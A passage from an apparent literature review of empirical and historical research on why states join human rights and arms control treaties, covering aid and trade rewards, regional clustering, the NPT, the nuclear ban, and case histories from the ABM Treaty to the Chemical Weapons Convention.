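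Simmons finds more support for her ideas about domestic institutions. Countries with legal systems inherited from Britain committed themselves less to the civil rights covenant and to three of the other five treaties, even after she controlled for religion. This fits her argument that some governments stay out because they cannot predict what independent judges will do with a treaty. Left-wing governments committed themselves more to every treaty except the one on children's rights. Simmons points out that the most committed countries, in Scandinavia, had had stable left-leaning governments for at least a generation, which makes it less likely that these governments were trying to bind conservative successors.

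Simmons's 2009 book adds that autocratic governments tended to ratify the civil rights covenant late in their time in office. Nielsen and Simmons interpret this as a sign of short-term domestic motives. The timing fits the idea that some rulers expect to leave office before the treaty causes trouble.

### Dictators with organised opponents

Vreeland (2008) and Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) use domestic politics to explain why some dictatorships join the torture convention. In Schoner's summary, this research finds that powerful domestic opponents give a dictator a reason to ratify without intending to improve human rights practices. The two theories differ over whether ratification placates the opposition or intimidates it.

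Both theories predict that torture and ratification go together among dictatorships, and Hathaway's estimates suggest that they do. But those estimates would also fit her view that abusive dictators join because they have little to fear. Researchers need evidence of how opponents reacted, as well as data on who ratified, to tell these explanations apart.

Schoner doubts that either theory extends to the Optional Protocol. A dictator might ratify the torture convention to calm opponents, but giving them a complaints procedure would help them organise against the regime.

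### Copying the neighbours

Every study that looks for regional clustering in ratifications finds it, but the researchers disagree about why it occurs. Simmons finds that a country's commitment to each of six treaties rises with the average commitment in its region, in all but one of her models. She attributes this to social pressure from other governments. Hathaway finds that each extra percentage point of regional membership raises a state's chance of joining by up to about 2 percent, but the effect is no longer statistically significant when she controls for the region itself. Countries in the same region may therefore make similar choices because they share a history, culture or level of wealth, rather than because they copy each other.

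Cole groups countries by broad cultural tradition, such as Islamic or Latin American. Ratifications of the covenants spread within these groups, but ratifications of the Optional Protocol did not. States that belonged to more international organisations joined the covenants sooner and the protocol later. Acculturation explains the pattern for the covenants but not for the protocol, so it seems to influence governments mainly when joining a treaty demands little of them.

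### Whether other states pay governments to join

If governments join treaties to gain aid, trade or praise, some of these rewards should arrive after they ratify. Nielsen and Simmons looked for such rewards after ratification of the civil rights covenant, its Optional Protocol, the torture convention and Article 22 of that convention, which lets individuals file complaints. They reasoned that if governments received no reward for joining these prominent agreements, they were unlikely to be rewarded for joining less prominent ones.

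In their analysis of aid and economic agreements, Nielsen and Simmons treat each ratification as an eleven-year episode, covering the year of ratification and the five years on either side. They compare these episodes with eleven-year periods in which a country did not ratify. Even before joining, countries that ratified the torture convention were richer and freer than others, traded more and received less aid, so a simple comparison might make their lower aid look like a penalty for ratifying. Nielsen and Simmons therefore match each episode with the most similar period of non-ratification, then adjust for the remaining differences. They also control for how governments actually treated their citizens, because donors might reward better conduct rather than ratification itself.

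#### Aid

The aid data cover 120 developing countries and Western donors from 1986 to 2010. The main analysis includes only donors that had ratified the same agreement, since they had the most reason to reward others for joining. The table gives the estimated change in aid from one donor over six years, in dollars per person in the receiving country. The 90 percent interval is the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well.

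| Agreement ratified | Estimated change | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights covenant | +1.25 | −0.23 to +2.74 |
| Optional Protocol | +1.13 | −0.28 to +2.54 |
| Torture convention | +1.25 | −0.11 to +2.60 |
| Article 22 | −0.66 | −1.95 to +0.63 |

All four intervals include zero. Nielsen and Simmons also ran the analysis in 448 other ways, for example with different time windows or with all donors, and found a reward in only 16 of them.

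Officials in two generous donor countries said they did not tie aid to ratification. Norway spends about 1 percent of its national income on aid and has ratified more human rights treaties than any other country. Its foreign ministry said treaty membership did not affect its aid decisions. A former head of the German foreign office's human rights department said Germany urged governments to ratify but did not make aid depend on it. He thought open pressure mostly satisfied the public at home. Officials may not admit to buying ratifications, but these answers agree with the figures.

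Donors also have better ways to judge a government. When the United States Congress banned economic aid to severe abusers in 1975, it commissioned reports on each recipient's human rights practices.

#### Trade and investment agreements

Trade agreements are the main exception. Ratifying the civil rights covenant raised the chance of a trade agreement with another member within six years by 2.5 percentage points, and accepting Article 22 raised it by 2.6 points. Ratifying the torture convention or the Optional Protocol had no such effect. Nielsen and Simmons consider the increase too small to motivate a government.

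Their estimate is for a single pair of countries, however. A state with 50 possible partners could expect about 1.25 extra agreements in six years, which might be enough to matter to its government. Trade blocs complicate this calculation, because a country that joins one gains agreements with all its members at once. Nielsen and Simmons found no detectable increase in actual trade, which is a stronger reason to doubt the reward.

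The results for investment treaties are inconsistent. Countries that ratified the civil rights covenant were 2.9 percentage points less likely to conclude an investment treaty with another member, and those that ratified the Optional Protocol were 8.7 points less likely. No theory predicts a punishment for joining, and Nielsen and Simmons regard the Optional Protocol result as a puzzle. They report no evidence of a reward for Article 22, but their 90 percent interval lies entirely above zero. This is weak evidence of a reward, because the estimate just misses the usual test of significance and comes from their smallest sample.

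#### Praise

Nielsen and Simmons used software and their own reading to search 34,335 European Union press releases from 1985 to 2010 for praise. They found only 16 that praised countries for joining or carrying out a human rights agreement, and five of those merely listed several ratifications in a longer statement. Most of the praise for individual countries came in 2009 and 2010, long after the largest waves of ratification. They also came across 31 releases that criticised governments for breaking treaties they had joined.

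The United States showed even less interest. Of 3,625 State Department press briefings from 1991 to 2008, 151 mentioned a country around the time it ratified one of the four agreements. Nielsen and Simmons read all 151 and found none that praised the ratification. In March 2002 the department welcomed Mexico's efforts against drug smuggling, but it said nothing when Mexico joined the Optional Protocol four days later. The only allusion to a ratification was a complaint that Cuba was trying to look more open while cracking down on activists.

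Ratification did not bring subtler kinds of approval either. After a country ratified, European and American officials did not use more positive words near its name, and it did not receive more official visits. Amnesty International did not publish fewer critical reports about it. These results are evidence against the idea that governments join to be praised or to escape criticism, but weaker evidence against acculturation, which does not depend on praise.

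### What the missing rewards can rule out

Finding no clear reward is different from showing that none exists. To show that a reward is negligible, a researcher must first decide how large it would have to be to matter, then check whether the data exclude anything that large. Nielsen and Simmons set the minimum at $2 of aid per person over six years, or a rise of one percentage point in the chance of an economic agreement. By these standards, they can rule out a meaningful reward in five of their twelve tests:

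- aid for accepting Article 22;
- trade agreements for joining the torture convention;
- investment treaties for joining the torture convention, the civil rights covenant or the Optional Protocol.

For the civil rights covenant, the data rule out only aid rewards above $2.74 per person. Donors gave an average of $7.40 per person over six years, so a reward worth more than a third of average aid is still possible. The data therefore contradict the claim that large rewards are normal, but are consistent with modest ones.

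Some countries could also be rewarded for ratifying even if the average country is not. Nielsen and Simmons repeated their analysis for countries where rewards seemed most likely, including allies, former colonies, poorer states and partial democracies. They found no aid reward in any group. Investment treaties became more likely in 11 of 48 combinations of human rights treaty and country group, with no clear pattern.

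These studies may not have measured every reward for ratifying. Hathaway notes that developing countries must ratify several human rights treaties to benefit from a European scheme of lower tariffs. The European Union grants these tariffs itself, so they would not appear in a count of trade agreements, though a large benefit should show up in trade figures. She adds that countries must join the European Convention on Human Rights before they can join the Union, and that membership in the Union is a much greater reward than a little extra aid.

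Threats are even harder to detect. If a donor threatens to cut a government's aid unless it ratifies, and the government ratifies, the aid continues and nothing changes in the data. Comparing it with states that refused would reveal the threat only if some governments defied it and the donor then cut their aid. Nielsen and Simmons cite research that found no case of the European Union invoking the human rights clause in its agreements because a country had refused to ratify a treaty. This makes such threats less plausible, but there would also be no such cases if the threats always worked.

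A government might also ratify because it expects a reward that never arrives. Nielsen and Simmons reply that governments would stop expecting rewards if none arrived. This is plausible over several decades, because governments that ratified late could see what earlier ones had received. But a government ratifies each treaty only once, and its aid rises and falls for many other reasons. If researchers with hundreds of matched pairs cannot rule out a modest reward, a finance minister could easily believe in a reward that does not exist.

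Data on which countries joined are better evidence of whether governments hoped for aid in return. If they did, the countries most in need of aid should have been the most likely to join. Simmons found that neither dependence on aid nor borrowing from the International Monetary Fund made a country more likely to commit itself to the civil rights covenant. Together with the lack of rewards for joining, this finding makes payment a poor general explanation for why countries joined.

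### Repressive states that depend on Europe

Schoner argues that earlier researchers missed a narrower incentive by treating Western countries as a single group. The European Union supports international complaints procedures, while the United States distrusts them and has accepted none. Schoner therefore studies 88 repressive countries that had ratified the civil rights covenant to see which later joined its Optional Protocol. The countries most likely to join depended heavily on the European Union or its members for trade and aid, and had weak courts and legislatures. The main results disappear when Schoner uses trade with the United States instead.

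The finding about courts and legislatures supports Hathaway's theory of domestic enforcement, but the finding about trade and aid is harder to reconcile with the missing rewards. American indifference cannot easily explain this discrepancy, because Nielsen and Simmons's main aid analysis included only donors that had ratified the agreement in question. The United States had not ratified the Optional Protocol, so their estimate for that treaty already excluded American aid.

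But both findings could be correct. Governments that rely on Europe may join hoping to protect the trade and aid they already have, even if Europe gives them nothing extra. Another possible explanation is that countries that trade heavily with Europe are often close to it, and might have joined because their neighbours did.

Schoner identifies repressive countries with a measure that the political scientist Christopher Fariss published in 2014. It estimates a government's underlying level of abuse from several imperfect sources and allows for monitors becoming stricter over time. Hathaway and Cole used scores taken more directly from annual reports by Amnesty International or the State Department. If monitors did become stricter, those scores would make later governments look worse than earlier ones that behaved the same way. This could distort the link between abuse and joining, because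 so many states ratified in the early 1990s. Schoner uses the newer measure only to choose which countries to study, so the paper does not show whether the older findings would hold with that measure.

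## Statistical studies of who joins arms control treaties

Few researchers have studied the ratification of arms control treaties statistically. Those who have find that, as with human rights treaties, states tend to join when their neighbours do. But a state that expects a treaty to weaken its defences usually stays out, even if most of its neighbours have joined.

### Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty

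Much of this work concerns the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970. The treaty lets five states keep nuclear weapons, while all other members promise never to acquire them and accept inspections of their nuclear plants. In return, the treaty offers members help with civilian nuclear power and commits the five to pursue disarmament.

In *Leaders and Laggards* (2004), Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar asked why some states joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty earlier than others. They considered many motives, including the combined effect of a dangerous neighbourhood and a defence pact, and that of advanced industry and high energy needs. Karlas (2023), in *State commitments and inhumane conventional weapons*, summarises their work and several later studies as finding that allies of the United States or the Soviet Union were more likely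 to ratify, and states involved in military disputes were less likely to.

The link with alliances has two possible explanations. A state under American protection gives up less by renouncing nuclear weapons than a state that faces a hostile neighbour alone. A protector can also press its allies to ratify. Both explanations predict the same ratifications.

Archival evidence shows that pressure sometimes influenced ratification. Italy, Japan and South Korea had all delayed ratifying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but ratified it within about two years of India's nuclear test in May 1974. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney 2020) traces these decisions to a change of policy by the countries' nuclear suppliers. In 1969 President Nixon had ordered American officials not to press other countries to ratify. After the test, Canada explicitly made ratification a condition for supplying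 uranium to Italy and reactors to South Korea. American officials were less direct, but led Italy and Japan to believe that their nuclear supplies depended on ratification.

Yet a 2009 statistical study by Fuhrmann found that NPT members were on average no more likely than other states to receive civilian nuclear technology. The archival evidence is compatible with this result, although O'Mahoney treats it as a challenge. As with aid and human rights treaties, a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out, so it doesn't show up in the statistics, but in this case the archives record it.

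### Whether the treaty restrained its members

States that ratified the NPT might not have built nuclear weapons even without the treaty, so the selection effect is a problem here too. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an article from the American think tank CSIS, reports that six of 13 quantitative studies linked the treaty to less proliferation. The other seven found mixed results or no significant link.

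Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu, who compiled that count, tried to remove the selection effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by allowing for each state's general willingness to join treaties. Lupu explains the underlying method in a blog post about three human rights treaties. The method uses an algorithm that Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal created to map American legislators by their votes. Lupu treats joining a treaty as a vote in favour, so states that join the same treaties end up close together on the map. Researchers can use a state's position to estimate how likely it was to join a particular treaty, then compare members with non-members that were about equally likely to join.

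Fuhrmann and Lupu found that NPT members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons after this kind of adjustment. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* summarises the two reasons they suggest: inspections and reports make cheating riskier, and the treaty strengthens opponents of a bomb in domestic politics.

This adjustment gives better evidence than a simple comparison of members with non-members, but it doesn't account for unmeasured motives. Among states equally inclined to join treaties, those that secretly wanted a bomb may have been the ones that stayed out of the NPT. There are also few cases to study, because only India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and few states in any period have started a nuclear weapons programme.

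### The nuclear ban and the nuclear umbrella

Alliances have the opposite effect on membership in the 2017 UN Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons. An ally of the United States can join the NPT and remain under the American "nuclear umbrella", a promise of protection that includes nuclear weapons. To join the ban, the ally would have to give up the nuclear part of that protection or end its military cooperation with the United States.

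Mathy (2023), in *Why do states commit to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons?*, examines the choices of 197 states up to February 2023. By then, 68 had ratified the ban and 27 had only signed it. Another 40 had voted for the text without signing, and 62 had done none of these things. Mathy uses a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the probability of ratifying, and qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that consistently accompany an outcome. The four conditions are:

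- regional pressure, measured by the share of other states in the same regional group that signed or joined before the treaty took effect in January 2021;
- membership of one of the regional treaties that create nuclear-weapon-free zones, such as those covering Latin America and Africa;
- at least one local partner of the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons;
- possession of nuclear weapons or protection by a state that has them.

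The table combines Mathy's counts.

| Group of states | Number | Signed or ratified the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear-armed or under a nuclear umbrella | 44 | 1 (2%) |
| No nuclear protection, in a nuclear-free zone and under strong regional pressure | 83 | 70 (84%) |
| All others | 70 | 24 (34%) |

Kazakhstan is the one exception in the first row. It has a security guarantee from Russia but also belongs to Central Asia's nuclear-free zone. The other 43 states have not changed their positions in response to regional pressure.

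Local campaigners made little measurable difference. Among the 83 states in the second row, 87 percent of those with a partner of the campaign signed or ratified, compared with 82 percent of those without one, and the effect was not significant in the regression. But the presence of a local partner is a poor measure of influence. More than 400 of the campaign's 650 partners are in the United States or allied countries, where governments have the strongest reasons to refuse. Campaigners can also influence governments in countries where they have no partner. Ecuador had none, yet its representative credited civil society with bringing about the negotiations.

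As with human rights treaties, regional clustering does not prove that governments influenced each other. Most Caribbean governments, for example, may have signed because none of them had ever wanted nuclear weapons. The effect of membership in a nuclear-free zone is similarly hard to interpret. Mathy sees membership as a form of lock-in, because a state that has already renounced nuclear weapons wants to act consistently, but such a state also gives up almost nothing further by joining the ban.

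Mathy's model fails to explain Singapore and Argentina, which suggests that its measure of security is too narrow. Singapore has no nuclear guarantee, but it lets American forces use its naval bases and worried that the treaty might bar nuclear-armed ships from passing through. Argentina belongs to a nuclear-free zone and voted for the text, but it has not signed. Beatrice Fihn, then the campaign's director, attributed this to American pressure.

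### Landmines and other conventional weapons

Karlas studies three agreements on conventional weapons that cause indiscriminate or excessive suffering. A 1997 convention bans anti-personnel landmines, and a 2008 convention bans cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. The third, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, restricts several kinds of weapon through separate protocols.

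Earlier researchers argued that campaigners and sympathetic governments brought about these treaties by changing attitudes worldwide. Karlas accepts that this explains how the treaties came about. But, like Simmons on human rights, he objects that a worldwide change cannot explain why some states joined and others did not.

Karlas instead argues that democracies and states in regions with many treaty members tend to ratify, while an insecure environment delays or prevents ratification. The size of these effects depends on how much military value each treaty would take away. Karlas tests this with survival analysis, which researchers also use to study when states ratify human rights treaties. A state's record of fighting does not fully measure its insecurity, because a government may avoid war and still want landmines to deter a powerful neighbour. This reasoning fits the recent decisions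 of several of Russia's neighbours to leave the landmine convention.

A stricter treaty can have more members than a looser one. When Karlas wrote, 164 of 197 possible members had joined the outright ban on landmines, but only 125 had joined the looser 1980 convention. The ban on cluster munitions had 110 members. Many states may have had little use for landmines and so gave up little by accepting a complete ban. Many of the states outside these treaties have the weapons that the treaties cover.

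### Arms exporters and reputation

The Arms Trade Treaty requires governments to refuse certain weapons sales, such as those they know would contribute to genocide, and to assess the risks of others. The UN General Assembly adopted it in April 2013 by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to the ATT Secretariat's *Treaty Status*. By September 2022 it had 111 members.

Most large arms exporters have joined the UN Arms Trade Treaty. Alley (2022), in *UN Arms Trade Treaty's Difficult First Decade*, reports that eight of the 25 largest exporters in 2020 were not members. The other 17, or 68 percent, had joined, compared with about 56 percent of all states. But the eight non-members accounted for 62 percent of recorded exports, mostly because they included the United States and Russia. A study that counts each state once would therefore find that large exporters join readily, even though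 most exports came from non-members. SIPRI (2021), a Stockholm institute that tracks the arms trade, notes that campaigns for wider membership likewise measured success by the number of members, not their share of the trade.

Jennifer Erickson's *Dangerous Trade* (2015) argues that democracies that profit from arms exports came to support limits on them because they wanted a good reputation abroad. Erickson also argues that they became more careful about actual sales when scandals threatened their reputation at home. In this account, collateral consequences lead governments to join, and domestic enforcement leads some of them to comply. It could also explain why joining and exporting often go together, since governments can keep many arms sales secret and so gain approval for joining without changing much.

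Bromund and Mosley (2023), in *How Progressives Enable China's Exploitation of the Arms Trade Treaty*, attribute a similar motive to China, which they claim joined "to avoid isolation and to win cheap applause". They infer this motive without evidence from Chinese records, and their publisher, the Heritage Foundation, campaigns against American membership. Reputation alone also cannot explain which states join, because the United States and Russia could have gained the same applause by joining. Nielsen and Simmons found hardly any praise for governments that ratified human rights treaties, though a government may care more about avoiding criticism than earning praise.

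Countries that import weapons have different reasons to hesitate. Wilton Park, a British government conference centre, reports regional security worries, misunderstandings about what members must do, and a perception that the treaty serves only exporters. Some hesitant countries join later. Kytömäki (2017) counted 41 UN members that had signed but not joined, and by 2026 the number had fallen to 25.

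### How states design the two kinds of treaty

The terms of a treaty may also affect who joins. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) draws a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security from the UN's treaty register. About half contain rules for settling disputes. Fewer than a third of environmental agreements have such rules, roughly half the share among human rights agreements. By the time the agreements took effect, states had attached reservations to 32 percent of those on human rights and 1 percent of those on economics.

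International organisations take part in monitoring 63 percent of disarmament agreements, but fewer than a quarter of other security agreements. Koremenos argues that governments choose monitoring terms to solve particular problems, including the fear that others will cheat. Yet almost half of human rights agreements include formal punishments, while far fewer security agreements do. This makes sense if the real punishment for breaking an arms limit is that the other side rearms.

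Most agreements in the sample last for a fixed period and allow withdrawal. New START, an arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, had an initial term of ten years and let either side leave on three months' notice, whereas the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, has no end date and no withdrawal clause. Koremenos finds that agreements usually require longer notice when members have a strong incentive to cheat. The NPT does not fit this pattern well because it requires only three months' notice, apparently because governments want to be able to leave quickly when their survival may be at stake.

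In *Signed but Not Sealed*, Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues (2026) test whether demanding terms stop signatories from ratifying. Using a database of 128 arms control agreements, they examine whether the share of signatories that never ratified varies with the number of verification measures, whether the agreement has rules on compliance and disputes, and whether it has two parties or many. None of these had a statistically significant effect. Agreements with more verification measures had slightly fewer unratified signatures, but the link was weak. They conclude that domestic politics probably matters more, based on earlier research and individual cases rather than on the database.

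Their result comes from a two-day research event, and it does not show that inspections don't hurt an agreement's chances. States that object to inspections may never sign, so they would not be counted as signatories that failed to ratify. Coe and Vaynman's model also implies that the most intrusive agreements are never signed, and a database of completed treaties omits every negotiation that failed because of inspections.

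### Comparison with human rights treaties

Regional clustering and democracy predict membership in both fields. Legal tradition does too, but its effect on arms treaties is small. In data on 19 arms control treaties and 171 countries from 1975 to 2016, countries with civil law systems, which rely on written codes, ratified about 9 percent more treaties than common law countries. The difference appears only in models that treat Islamic and mixed legal systems as separate categories, and is significant only at the 10 percent level.

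Trade also predicts membership in treaties that offer no trade in return. Lupu (2016), in *Why Do States Join Some Universal Treaties but Not Others*, maps states' preferences across several policy areas and finds that trade is the clearest and most consistent predictor. States that trade heavily with each other tend to join the same treaties. This pattern may reflect shared interests or a wish to stay on good terms with trading partners, but it does not show that anyone pays states to ratify.

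Human rights and arms control treaties differ most in whether the states whose conduct they prohibit join them. Many dictatorships that torture have ratified the torture convention, but no nuclear-armed state, democratic or not, has joined the nuclear ban. Nuclear-armed dictatorships apparently expect even an unenforced promise to weaken their ability to deter an attack. Otherwise, they should have signed the ban as readily as abusive dictatorships signed the torture convention. The Arms Trade Treaty is closer to a human rights treaty in this respect, because each exporting government judges its own sales.

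Brender proposes in *Determinants of International Arms Control Ratification* that fast-growing countries ratify arms treaties to reassure declining powers that might otherwise attack them. China's choices offer this idea little support. It has joined the Arms Trade Treaty but not the bans on landmines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons, although joining those would do more to reassure a rival.

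### What the numbers miss about great powers

Statistics on universal treaties are a poor guide to rivals such as the United States and China. In a dataset of 197 states, only a handful are great powers, and the average result mostly describes countries that would never have built the weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states have refused the nuclear ban, so comparing them cannot show what might persuade one to join. These studies also leave out the agreements that limited the most dangerous arsenals, such as SALT I and the INF Treaty, which had only two parties when they were signed.

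Peace Research Center Prague's *New research on interstate rivalry and state support for arms control* describes a quantitative study which found that weaker states support arms control less when they have a major power as a rival, but found no such effect among major powers. The proposed explanation is that limiting a major rival's weapons brings a great power both larger benefits and larger drawbacks, while for a weaker state the drawbacks tend to outweigh the benefits.

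Another approach is to compare one great power's decisions over time. *Brakeman or booster* applies qualitative comparative analysis to 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021. It finds that the strength of conservative treaty sceptics in the Senate, combined with other conditions, contributed to the decline of American arms control after the Cold War. Twenty-four decisions are too few to measure the effect of each condition separately, and because all of them are American, they are not evidence of how Moscow or Beijing made its decisions.

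## Case histories of arms limits accepted, refused and abandoned

Officials who supported the same arms limit often expected different results from it, as their letters and memos show. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three purposes of arms control, each based on a different idea of what causes war.

Advocates of disarmament blame arms makers, armed forces and the attitudes they encourage. They want fewer weapons of every kind and treat each treaty as a step towards that. Advocates of stability blame weapons that reward whoever strikes first, and want permanent limits on them. Advocates of advantage blame aggressive states, and support a treaty only while it keeps those states weaker.

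### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system shoots down incoming missiles. A state that could stop most of a rival's retaliation might be readier to strike first, even though the system looks purely defensive. In the mid-1960s President Lyndon Johnson wanted to avoid the expense of an ABM race, but feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. Maurer traces the idea of a treaty to this problem, because a Soviet promise to hold back too would let Johnson do what he already preferred.

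Soviet leaders agreed to talks only as Johnson was leaving office. His successor, Richard Nixon, had promised voters some form of missile defence. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, thought American electronics and computing would make a US system far better than any Soviet one. In March 1969 Laird proposed a dozen missile defence sites, while the State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to ban such defences. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, was drawn to both positions. He told Nixon that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

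In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on the first phase of the system, and the vice president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would pay for only two sites in the near future, while the Soviet Union could build as many as it liked. So they began to favour a strict limit, which their opponents in the State Department also wanted, for quite different reasons. In April 1970 the United States proposed one or two sites for each side, and the Soviet Union immediately accepted the principle.

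When the Senate later seemed willing to fund more sites, the Pentagon sought better terms, asking for four American bases to one Soviet base. Nixon and Kissinger eventually decided that Moscow would accept only equal numbers. The treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two bases, later reduced to one. But the Pentagon had kept the right to test existing kinds of ABM equipment and to research new ones, though a complete ban would have been easier to verify. It also got a withdrawal clause, which the Soviet delegates thought unnecessary.

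Laird and Packard saw the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty as a way to hold the Soviet Union back until Congress was ready to pay for better missile defences. In the 1980s nuclear disarmers also began to support the treaty, because they believed deep cuts in missiles were possible only if neither side had defences. By the late 1990s many who sought a strategic advantage thought the technology was ready, and small missile arsenals in hostile states gave them a new reason to use it. Russia refused to amend the treaty, and President George W. Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave. Maurer sees the withdrawal as the natural result of one of the treaty's founding purposes.

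The internal record shows that Washington gave up sites Congress was unlikely to fund, so the treaty is hard to describe as a simple exchange of restraint. This fits the suspicion of Downs and colleagues that states mostly promise what they would do anyway. Washington still gained a limit on the number of Soviet sites, which American politics could not have imposed.

Maurer's interpretation of the treaty's end is less secure. Laird and Packard had left office decades before 2001, and they had not been concerned with the hostile states that worried Bush. Congress also voted in 1975 to close the only American missile defense base almost as soon as it opened, so the Pentagon got little of the practical experience it had wanted. Soviet motives are even harder to establish, and Maurer himself calls the evidence on them limited and mixed.

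### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

On 5 August 1963, just over nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. They could still test underground.

By then people in many countries feared fallout, the radioactive dust that tests scatter across borders. In March 1954 an American explosion at Bikini Atoll had covered a Japanese fishing boat in fallout, and one of the crew died that September. A few years later, researchers in St Louis began measuring strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in baby teeth. The three governments began an informal moratorium on testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the United States soon followed.

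The negotiators first sought a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismographs could not reliably distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so Washington insisted on inspections. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three a year. American negotiators asked for eight to ten, then for seven. Khrushchev, who suspected that inspectors would be spies, withdrew the offer. The partial ban avoided the problem because each side could detect the prohibited tests from outside the other's territory.

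There is good evidence that the Cuban missile crisis influenced the test ban. In his letter to Khrushchev of 28 October 1962, the day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles, President John F. Kennedy named a test ban as a priority. Washington and London had proposed a similar partial ban that August, and Moscow had rejected it. The terms barely changed over the following year, so something else must have changed the Soviet position. It may have been fear after the crisis, or the Soviet quarrel with China, which opposed the treaty. Talks between the two communist parties collapsed in Moscow in July 1963, while the test ban negotiators were meeting in the same city.

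Kennedy told Americans on television on 26 July that he expected the treaty to reduce tension, fallout and the spread of nuclear weapons, and to slow the arms race in a way that helped American security. On 15 July he had privately told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or let the United States do so. Khrushchev showed no interest. Kennedy was therefore also seeking an advantage over China through talks that he presented to the public as a step away from war.

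Kennedy helped to create the public pressure for the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. In August he encouraged a citizens' committee, organised by the magazine editor Norman Cousins, to campaign for it. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19. To win over the military, Kennedy promised a vigorous programme of underground tests. Most American and Soviet nuclear tests took place after the treaty came into force.

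The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty reduced fallout, which was a shared harm. It did much less to prevent nuclear war, since the United States and the Soviet Union went on improving their weapons. France and China refused to join, and France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. Their refusal illustrates the free-riding problem, but it did not deter the three original signatories, which cared mainly about one another.

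### The Biological Weapons Convention

On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and confine its research to defence. He asked for nothing in return, and described the weapons' consequences as "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable".

Officials had more practical reasons too. Germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can spread back to the attacker, so commanders could not count on them in battle. The United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled the president saying that the country would respond with them if anyone used germs against it. The United States also had an interest in discrediting a weapon that poor countries could make much more cheaply than an atomic bomb.

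The decision was also politically attractive. The use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam had caused protests, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an Army nerve gas test site in Utah. Nixon could answer his critics by giving up weapons that few people in his government wanted. The main exception was the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who preferred to keep an offensive option.

Britain proposed a treaty against biological weapons in 1969. In March 1971 the Soviet Union stopped insisting that it cover chemical weapons too. Governments signed the convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. Members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but no inspectors check that they comply. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Because the United States had already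 decided to give up its biological weapons, signing a treaty without inspections required no further military sacrifice.

The Soviet Union cheated on a vast scale. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation that employed tens of thousands of people and hid much of the country's weapons work. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

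Nixon's decision comes close to a non-reciprocal commitment on weapons, because he did not wait for Soviet restraint. The United States also did not restart its offensive programme when evidence of Soviet cheating emerged. But its restraint lasted partly because it saw little value in the weapon, and a state cannot assume that its rivals share such a judgement. Soviet planners evidently did not, and the convention may even have given them an advantage, since they could continue while their main rival had stopped.

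### The Chemical Weapons Convention and its trade penalties

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, has the inspections that the biological treaty lacks. Members must declare and destroy their stocks, and an organisation in The Hague inspects military sites and chemical plants. A member may also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory.

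The convention also restricts trade with countries that have not joined. It sorts chemicals into three lists, or schedules, according to how dangerous they are and how widely industry uses them. Members may not trade chemicals on the first list with non-members, and since April 2000 the same ban has covered the second list, which includes chemicals with some commercial uses. Members may export chemicals on the third list, which industry uses in large amounts, to non-members only if the buyer certifies that it will not use them to make weapons.

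These penalties make existing trade depend on membership, rather than opening new markets as a tariff agreement does. A country that stays out therefore loses business, whereas a country outside the test ban still benefits from reduced fallout. In principle, this directly discourages free-riding.

The penalties came up when the United States Senate debated the convention in April 1997. The convention was due to come into force on the 29th with or without the United States. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, supported ratification and warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports. This was only about 1 percent of the industry's foreign sales, but it gave the Clinton administration a commercial argument for a security treaty, backed by companies that would have to admit inspectors.

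Opponents, led by Senator Jesse Helms, replied that hostile states would stay out or cheat, and that inspectors could learn trade secrets. They also feared that two articles on technical cooperation would help countries such as Iran acquire chemical technology. Clinton promised the Republican leader, Trent Lott, that he would be prepared to withdraw if countries misused those articles. On 24 April the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, seven more than needed.

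The votes do not show how many senators changed their minds because of the penalties. The margin was so narrow that industry's support may have been decisive, but Lott's decision to vote in favour probably mattered too. The convention also required little military sacrifice, since it committed other countries to do what the United States had largely decided to do by itself. A 1985 law had already ordered the destruction of most American chemical weapons, and President George H. W. Bush had renounced their use in 1991.

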